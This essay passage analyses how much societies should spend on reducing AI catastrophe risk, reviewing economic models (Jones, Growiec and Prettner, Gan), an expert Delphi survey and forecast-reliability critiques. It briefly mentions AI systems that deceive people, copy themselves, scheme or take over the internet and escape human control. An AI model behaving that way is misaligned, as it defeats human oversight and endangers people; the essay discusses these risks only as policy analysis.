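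The ranges for φ and ξ are assumptions. For a rougher calculation, he assumes that if everyone spent 1% more on safety, the risk would fall by at least 0.01% of its size. He argues only that this is plausible.

An even spread from 0 to 1 is fairly optimistic, though it may look like a neutral way to express ignorance. It implies a 90% chance that money could remove more than a tenth of the risk, and about a 90% chance that spending one year's GDP would eliminate more than a tenth of the removable part. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that no spending would help would set φ to zero in half of the runs. The average would then fall to about 4%, and about two thirds of the runs would give zero.

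In each run, the planner knows φ and ξ and chooses the best budget for them. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing either, so its best choice may differ from the average of the best budgets across runs.

### The cost over ten years

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with a simple comparison of costs and benefits, in which the programme costs about four times the value of the risk reduction. Spending that share of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income, or $134,000 per person at the paper's figure of $85,000 a year. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million.

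The discrepancy seems to come from a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but his equation for the best budget treats the whole ten-year period as a single unit of consumption, so the benefit reflects ten years of spending and the cost only one. Under the first-order condition in dollars, spending is worthwhile as long as another dollar per person lowers the risk by more than about one in ten million. With the values in his main calculation, even the first dollar per person lowers it by only about one in 25 million.

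Charging for all ten years changes the best budget as much as dividing the risk by ten would. The 15.8% budget is then best for a baseline risk of 10%, and the best budget at a 1% risk is zero. With φ and ξ at 0.5, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds roughly 2.4%. The simulations have the same mismatch, with periods of five to twenty years.

The paper is an early draft (version 0.5). This correction doesn't refute its argument for people who accept the widely quoted 10% estimates, but it does remove the support for heavy spending at a risk of 1%. The corrected budget still depends heavily on φ and ξ, because at a 10% risk, cutting either one fivefold reduces it to zero.

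### Lashkari's objection

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2023), Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions whether a society can choose its safety spending separately from its AI development. (The slides are dated 2023, although they discuss the 2025 paper.) In an earlier model, Jones asked how much AI a society should use, given that it brings both growth and danger. In the 2025 model, he takes AI development as given and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. Lashkari points out that most measures that Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed in 2024 would also affect AI development.

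If he is right, the budget is only part of the cost. A licensing rule might need only a small agency to run it, but if the rule delayed a useful medical system by a year, C should also include the lost benefits. The rule might also lower the risk by more than its budget would lead one to expect, because slower development gives researchers more time. Safety research can instead speed up development. If it makes AI systems more reliable, companies may sell more of them and build the next generation sooner.

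The model excludes that last possibility because it assumes that spending never increases the risk, so a programme's Δ can be zero but not negative. Lashkari also notes that AI investment was about 1% of American GDP at the time. A safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would have been about sixteen times that, and it is hard to believe that so much money would leave AI development unchanged.

He also considers people who dislike acting on probabilities that they can't pin down. Such people might judge each option by the least favourable probability that they can't rule out. If they can't rule out that safety spending is useless, then on that assumption every budget leaves the same risk, so the best budget is zero. Caution about whether spending works can therefore support doing nothing, even though caution about the size of the danger usually supports spending.

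### Cost-benefit analysis for governments

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, without any appeal to the far future. They think democratic governments can't rely on the longtermist argument, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now to reduce the risk.

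On their conservative estimate, a $400 billion programme would bring benefits of $646 billion, or about $1.60 for each dollar spent. Those benefits are proportional to the reduction in risk that they assume, so the programme breaks even if it delivers about 62% of that reduction. If it delivers half, the benefits are $323 billion and the government loses $77 billion.

*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* follows up their argument with lower risk estimates from a 2022 tournament run by the organisation now called the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the post, even those forecasts imply quite high spending on reducing these risks, "conditional on there being sufficiently cost-effective ways to do so", a condition that the one percent slogan omits.

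### The price of removing the risk entirely

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at far larger sums. They consider transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people, and divide the probability of doom into four parts:

1. Transformative AI arrives.
2. It takes over society's most important decisions.
3. Its goals are misaligned with human flourishing from the start.
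4. If its goals are well aligned at first, they later go wrong and nobody can correct them.

They ask what share of its consumption humanity would give up every year, forever, to guarantee that AI turns out well. The share is 87.5% if there is a 10% chance of extinction at the moment of takeover, AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year, and people discount the future at 3% a year. If the third and fourth probabilities are only 1% each, the share is still at least 10%.

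Growiec and Prettner link the 10% figure to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, who puts p(doom) below 0.01%. But the calculation starts after AI has taken over, when the two 1% probabilities add up to a risk of about 2%. To reproduce LeCun's overall estimate, they also assume a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives and a 1% chance that it then takes over, which makes the total risk about 200 times smaller. Someone who shares his view therefore has no reason to pay 10% of consumption before knowing that a takeover will happen.

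The comparison also assumes an efficacy of 1, since people would be paying to move from a world with AI risk to one with none. The result is therefore the highest price worth paying for a perfect remedy. If the other assumptions stay the same, a remedy that removes only part of a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth much less.

| Share of the risk removed | Share of yearly consumption worth paying |
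|---|---|
| All of it | 87.5% |
| Half | 66% |
| A hundredth | 2.3% |
| A thousandth | 0.23% |
| None | 0% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", and they cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. The conclusion doesn't follow from the willingness to pay for a perfect remedy, but it could hold even if spending reduced the risk very little. Americans consume about $19 trillion a year by the paper's figures, and 0.23% of that is more than $40 billion. If the risk is 10% and $40 billion a year would remove a thousandth of it, the United States alone should spend hundreds of times what the whole world spent in 2020. The model can't be used to determine whether $40 billion a year would reduce the risk by that much.

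An efficacy of 1 is more reasonable in another of their comparisons, between building transformative AI and never building it, because AI that nobody builds can't kill anyone. The risk they find acceptable in exchange for faster growth then depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, they find that humanity should accept a risk of up to 45% if that value declines slowly, as it does under the logarithmic formula many economists use. With a somewhat faster decline, which they consider more realistic, the limit falls to 0.28%. The comparison fits a decision by humanity as a whole, but not one by a single country.

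### Gan's two promises

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, November 2026) models a regulator who wants to make two promises when the productivity of safety research is unknown. The first is a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe in any month. The second is that no stage of AI development will come more than a year later than it would have at full speed, since a longer delay could let a rival country take the lead.

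In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, developing stronger AI and doing safety research. The danger comes from operating the current system, where it adds up month by month, and from each step to a stronger system. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both dangers by the same proportion, for the current system and every later one. Gan measures the productivity of this research against a value of 1, which he fitted to judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

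To keep both promises, the laboratory has to learn enough before time runs out. In the main scenario, the calculation has four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows. Researchers have to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
2. At the fitted productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, this takes at least 17.2 months.
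3. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may take 12 months longer, so the laboratory has 30 months.
4. If productivity is below 17.2 / 30, or about 0.57 of the fitted value, 30 months are not enough.

A regulator who can't rule out a productivity below 0.57 therefore can't guarantee both promises under any rule. Pausing, slowing down or reordering the research doesn't help, because the laboratory would still run out of time. A productivity of 0.57 isn't enough either, because the calculation gives every computer to safety research for the whole 30 months, which leaves none for developing the AI.

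Gan also describes a policy that works at a somewhat higher productivity. The laboratory spends the first 12 months on safety research alone, then follows the original 18-month development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that first year, so the laboratory needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to keep to the original pace. It uses the rest for safety research. Under this policy, the laboratory keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither finds a policy that works nor proves that none exists.

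At the fitted research productivity, the policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 2%, an efficacy of about 97%. At a lower productivity of exactly 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% probability. The probability at full speed would then be above 75%, so Δ would be more than 67 percentage points.

Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive over five years. They get nothing for the first 30 months, until development is complete. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the laboratory could begin with only 7.5 months of pure safety research and then serve customers while it developed the AI. The loss would fall to 4.1%, but the risk at the fitted productivity would be 8%, compared with 2% under the original policy, because the new policy would only just meet the ceiling.

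A ceiling on monthly risk can still allow a high total risk. In this scenario the ceiling is about 4.8% a month, and a laboratory that stayed at it for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe. The policies leave far less total risk because they keep monthly risk well below the ceiling most of the time.

### If safety research achieves nothing

Gan also examines the case in which safety research has zero productivity. A slower pace can then increase the risk, because the world spends more months with dangerous systems and learns nothing that makes them safer. One proposed rule reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research. In the scenario, it delays the final system by a year and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another rule makes laboratories use older AI systems for their research, and it raises the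 probability by 16.8 points. If safety research is useless, a regulator who adopted either rule because p was 75% would therefore increase the risk.

The effect of a pause is harder to judge because it depends on when the pause starts. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it. The first system isn't very dangerous, and computing power grows during the pause, so the laboratory later moves through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts after about month 12.8 raises the risk, because the laboratory keeps a much more dangerous system running while it waits. The results also assume that each step to a stronger system is no more dangerous when taken twice as fast. If it is more dangerous, even the early pause could raise the risk.

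Gan repeats the calculation for full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% instead of 75%, lowering the ceiling in the same proportion, and the minimum productivity stays at 0.57. The minimum depends on how far researchers have to reduce the danger and how quickly they can learn to do so. Two regulators with very different estimates of p(doom) could therefore need the same evidence about safety research before making their promises.

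The 0.69 is less reliable because it depends on the assumption that what researchers learn from early systems applies fully to later ones. If half that knowledge becomes useless by the time the final system arrives, the same policy needs a productivity above the fitted value. Gan also assumes that laboratories follow the rules and that inspectors can measure the monthly risk. The fitted value is a judgement, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe.

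## Estimates of how far AI safety measures lower the risk

Other estimates of how far safety measures lower the risk are judgements too. The widely quoted 10% estimates cover only the baseline risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts how likely various catastrophes are and how likely they would be if governments and organisations made an effort to prevent them. The same experts' answers therefore give both the probability of catastrophe (p) and the probability that an intervention averts it (q).

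### A survey with and without mitigation

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's answers and reasons. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to AI-designed weapons. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic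 and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks.

Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy. Their probabilities are not estimates of p(doom), because this is far short of extinction: a million people are about one in 8,000 of the world's population. They note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030.

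The threshold also combines losses of very different sizes. If each life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. Lowering the probability by one percentage point is then worth $100 billion for the deaths and $1 billion for the financial loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

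Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it was at least 5% for all 24 and stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, help develop weapons or spread copies of themselves. Their baseline risk is 21.5% and their residual risk is 12%, so Δ is 9.5 percentage points and efficacy is 9.5 / 21.5, or about 44%. The table gives the same calculation for three other risks. "Competitive dynamics" means races that lead companies or states to release unsafe systems.

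| Risk | p | q | Δ | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 points | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9.0 points | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7.0 points | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 points | 58% |

The study rounds these residual risks to whole numbers, so each efficacy could be about three points higher or lower. The probabilities for different risks can't be added to get an overall chance of catastrophe, because one event could belong to several categories.

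On average, these experts think a realistic effort would remove roughly 40% to 60% of each of these risks. If they are right, AI safety is not a Pascal's mugging for the governments and companies that could make the effort. But the study is weaker evidence about the probability that an intervention averts a catastrophe than about the probability of catastrophe.

### What the experts were imagining

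Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the mitigations short, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. One expert might have been thinking of a worldwide licensing system and another of better testing by a few companies. The 44% is therefore the estimated efficacy of an unspecified package, and nobody can divide it among the laws, treaties and research programmes the package might contain.

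The scenario also assumes that the effort takes place, so a campaign for it would remove much less than 44% of the risk unless the campaign was almost certain to succeed.

The study also can't show that mitigation is worth its cost, because the experts gave no costs and the scenario describes the efforts as cost-effective from the start. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not ask which mitigations would work or how tractable each risk is. They suggest that another Delphi study could ask experts to assess specific measures.

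The largest falls in percentage points were mostly among the risks with the highest baselines. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find those risks easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that larger numbers may have more room to fall. Their data can't separate these explanations. Dividing each fall by p partly corrects for the third, and the remaining differences are suggestive. Experts expected mitigation to remove a larger share of the risk from competition than from concentrated power. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

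Average answers can hide disagreement about efficacy. Suppose one expert thinks mitigation would cut a risk from 40% to 20%, and another thinks the risk is 2% with or without it. Their average estimates are 21% without mitigation and 11% with it, which imply an efficacy of 48%, although the second expert thinks mitigation would achieve nothing. The experts in the study differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, so those who gave the highest figures have the most influence on the efficacies in the table.

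The experts may also have been too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues say that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. If the experts' estimates of p and q for dangerous capabilities were both double the correct figures, those figures would be 10.75% and 6%. Efficacy would still be 44%, but Δ would be only 4.75 percentage points. Exaggerating both probabilities by the same factor doesn't change efficacy, but overestimating how well mitigation works inflates it.

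The study's other measure of mitigation is the fall in average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Across the 24 risks, the fall ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 points, with a median of 0.44. This is a poor guide to expected loss, because the levels represent very unequal amounts of harm. Moving 11% of the probability from catastrophic to negligible lowers the average by 0.44, and so does moving 44% from minor to negligible, but the first change might save a million lives in a case where the second saves none. The fall was statistically significant for every risk, which is good evidence that the experts consistently expect mitigation to help, though it can't show whether they are right.

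Saeri and colleagues conclude that much more action is needed, because many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. A high residual risk shows that the imagined package is not enough, but a larger package might not reduce it further. They recognise this elsewhere, writing that a catastrophic risk that nobody can mitigate might call for a different approach, such as a moratorium or helping society to adapt.

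### The AI Futures Project's 75% and 40%

Two papers by the economist Li Gan use a much higher baseline, a 75% probability of catastrophe if AI develops at full speed. With a 12-month pause, the probability is 40%, which gives a Δ of 35 percentage points and an efficacy of about 47%. Gan takes both probabilities from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose proposals for slowing development appear in *How to pace the US frontier*.

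The 75% is the probability that humans irreversibly lose control of AI during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group expects this period to last 18 months at full speed. The 75% assumes that a takeoff happens, so someone who accepts it and gives a takeoff a 50% chance this decade has a p of 37.5% for the decade from loss of control during a takeoff.

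The AI Futures Project gave the 40% estimate for a system in which outside assessors estimate how much risk each company is creating and the government sets a limit. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assigned it instead to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, and calls this "a modeling choice". Citing the AI Futures Project for the claim that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40% therefore attributes Gan's assumption to it.

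Gan then worked backwards from the 40% to find how productive safety research would have to be for a year's pause to have that effect. A month of research at its usual scale would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. Because Gan fitted the model to reproduce the 40%, its agreement with the AI Futures Project is no evidence that a pause would work. Gan acknowledges this and presents the numbers as implications of the group's judgements.

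Other people's estimates of the baseline are lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. These estimates cover different events and periods, so they don't directly contradict the 75%. In the second paper, Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% risk at full speed and assumes that the pause reduces it in the same proportion as before, which lowers the risk to 10%.

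Efficacy is now 60% instead of 47%, although Gan has not made the pause any stronger. In both cases, the pause removes about 63% of the danger that would have accumulated month by month. But when the danger is high, a world that avoids one catastrophe is quite likely to suffer another later in the takeoff, so removing 63% of the danger reduces the probability of catastrophe by a smaller share. Anyone who applies an efficacy from a high-risk forecast to a low-risk one, or vice versa, should therefore adjust it.

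The same paper examines a measure that doesn't slow development. The laboratory moves computing power from customers to safety research, with more of the extra research early in the takeoff. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during that period. A starting risk of 75% falls to 51%, and a starting risk of 25% falls to 14%, which gives efficacies of 32% and 44%. These results use the same fitted productivity, so they also depend on the 40% judgement.

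### Amodei's case for more time

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to "pace the frontier". Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts one of his concerns, that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet through a network of compromised computers. That is a claim about baseline risk. According to Gan, Amodei also argued that slowing down could allow a year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing, and that today's AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

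Unlike the one percent slogan, this argument explains how the measure would reduce the risk, but it depends on several further assumptions.

Companies would have to spend the extra time on safety. The AI Futures Project points out that a company that slows development can use the spare computing power for safety research, or earn money by running its existing models for customers. It suggests the government could require companies to use a certain percentage of their computing power for safety. Under Gan's assumptions, a year's pause would lower a 75% risk to about 57% if all computing power went to customers, and to 40% if safety research kept its usual 5% share. The risk would fall to about 15% if safety research also received the half of computing power that had been developing stronger AI.

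Research must also be productive enough in absolute terms. If AI models have made safety researchers ten times as productive as they were a few years ago, a year of work that used to remove a thousandth of the risk would now remove about a hundredth, leaving nearly all of it. Gan calls Amodei's claim a reason for optimism, but not a number that a regulator can rely on.

Finally, a slowdown works only if rivals do not use the time to overtake the leader. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On these figures, the first year of Amodei's two-year slowdown might use up the whole lead, and the second would require the rival to slow down too. Semafor reports that the group's *AI 2040: Plan A* calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a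 temporary pause.

### From laboratory results to efficacy

Experiments can show that a safety technique works on particular failures. In August 2026, for example, a study reported that automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research themselves) had mitigated ten alignment failures. Its results measure success only on the failures chosen for the study. Using them to estimate e, the share of catastrophe risk removed, requires at least three other numbers.

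The table uses two sets of invented figures. In both, the fixes remove 80% of the failures in tests, and the developers who adopt them account for half of the risk.

| | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of catastrophe risk that comes from such failures | 30% | 5% |
| Reduction in those failures during tests | 80% | 80% |
| Share of that reduction that lasts in more capable systems | 50% | 10% |
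| Share of the risk from developers who adopt the fixes | 50% | 50% |
| Efficacy | 6% | 0.2% |

The same laboratory result is compatible with efficacies that differ thirtyfold. If p is 10%, Δ is 0.6 percentage points in the first case and 0.02 points in the second. OpenAI and Apollo Research's success rate of more than 90% against scheming also belongs in the second row.

Better experiments could narrow some of these gaps. Researchers could better judge how well a fix carries over by testing it on failures that nobody had seen when they designed it, or on a more capable model than the one they developed it on. The first row is much harder to estimate because it requires knowing how a catastrophe would come about. A study can include only failures that researchers already recognise and can score, and the most dangerous ones may be those that a model conceals or that appear only in later systems.

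The calculation also leaves out how developers respond when a model passes more tests. They may release it sooner or give it more power, which could cancel some of the benefit. On the other hand, automated research's ability to produce more fixes may be worth more than the ten fixes themselves. If AI systems can find and correct failures faster than human researchers, that supports Amodei's claim that safety research has become more productive, but it would still be unclear how much risk a month of such research removes.

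### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on figures like these. They say a forecaster can estimate a probability from the record of similar events, from a well-tested theory or from personal judgement. In their view, nothing similar enough to extinction caused by AI has happened before, and no theory predicts it the way physics predicts an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting an event that has never occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI development because of these forecasts and prefer policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible.

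Homeland Security News Wire makes a related complaint that once extinction appears on one side of a calculation, almost any sacrifice on the other side seems tolerable. The article argues that an outcome's severity is little evidence of its probability, and that "probability should be doing the work". It cites the Manhattan Project, where scientists worried in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it, and the first test went ahead three years later. The article argues that people who make alarming claims about AI should show the same discipline.

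The scientists of 1942 were right to investigate, but their decision differed from most decisions about AI in two ways. They had a theory from which to calculate the danger, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing for AI. They could also eliminate the risk of igniting the atmosphere by not detonating the bomb. Since that remedy had an efficacy of 1, they needed to know only p and what they would lose by cancelling the test. For an AI law that might remove 2% of the risk or none of it, even a perfect calculation of p would not settle the decision, which should be based on Δ.

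Errors in p carry over into Δ. If a measure removes a hundredth of the risk and estimates of p range from 0.1% to 75%, then Δ could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.75 percentage points. Estimating e more precisely would not narrow this 750-fold range.

However, a decision depends on whether p is above the break-even probability, p*. Sometimes the whole disputed range lies on one side of p*, and then the decision doesn't require a precise Δ. The table uses the same $3.4 quadrillion loss as the earlier worked example.

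| Cost | Share of the risk removed | p* | If p is between 0.1% and 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.03% | Worth it throughout |
| $1 billion | 0.0001% | 29% | Depends on p |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 2.9% | Depends on p |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% | 294% | Never worth it |

People whose estimates of p differ by a factor of 750 can still agree that the first measure is worth paying for and the last is not. The unreliability of the forecasts matters for the second and third. The second is cheap, but that isn't enough to settle whether to pay for it. The third removes 1% of the risk for $1 trillion, so a government considering it would have to decide whether p is above 2.9%, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it has no dependable way to find out.

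The size of the loss can change these verdicts. Counting everyone alive, rather than only Americans, lowers the threshold for the last measure from 294% to about 12%. This supports the argument in Homeland Security News Wire that a large enough loss makes expensive policies look tolerable, as long as they have some positive effect. In a comparison of two measures against the same catastrophe, p cancels out, so its unreliability doesn't affect which one to fund first.

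The objection applies more strongly to e than to p. Even for the first measure in the table, the estimate of e has only a modest margin for error. If p is 0.1%, the measure must remove at least 0.03% of the risk to be worth $1 billion, so it is not worth that much if its true efficacy is less than about a third of the estimate. The laboratory example showed how easily an estimate of e could be wrong by a factor of 30. And if a measure might do more harm than good, a higher p increases the potential harm. Showing that a policy is worthwhile at every plausible p therefore doesn't fully answer the objection, because the estimate of e is less reliable than the estimate of p.

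### Measures that need less precise estimates

Choosing measures with other benefits, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, makes a decision depend less on both numbers. Suppose a $1 billion programme to secure computer networks would prevent $1.2 billion of ordinary cybercrime. It would pay for itself even if p were zero. If it prevented only $900 million, the reduction in catastrophe risk would have to be worth only $100 million to cover the rest, so the break-even probability would be a tenth of what it would be without the other benefits. Both calculations assume that the programme doesn't increase the risk of catastrophe.

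Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also concludes that some preparation is warranted, though it finds the evidence uncertain on how far automated AI research would speed up progress or create severe risks. One reason it gives is that if AI causes disruption and governments have no plan, a public backlash might lead to badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

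Governments can also prepare an expensive measure and postpone the decision to use it. The Institute for Progress proposes treating "pacing" as an if-then commitment. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company began one of those kinds of research, the government would give it incentives to move resources into safer research, into protecting society or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

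Such a threshold works like a doctor's diagnostic test. Suppose p is 1%, and a warning sign would appear in 90% of the worlds heading for catastrophe and in 10% of the others. If the sign appears, the probability of catastrophe rises to

(0.9 × 1%) / (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99%) ≈ 8.3%

The $1 trillion measure that removes 1% of the risk is worth adopting only if the probability of catastrophe is above 2.9%. It isn't worth adopting when that probability is 1%, but it is once the warning sign has appeared, because the probability is then above 2.9%.

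Waiting may make the measure less effective. Suppose it can remove only 0.3% of the risk by the time the sign appears. Its break-even probability is then 9.8%, so a risk of 8.3% no longer justifies it.
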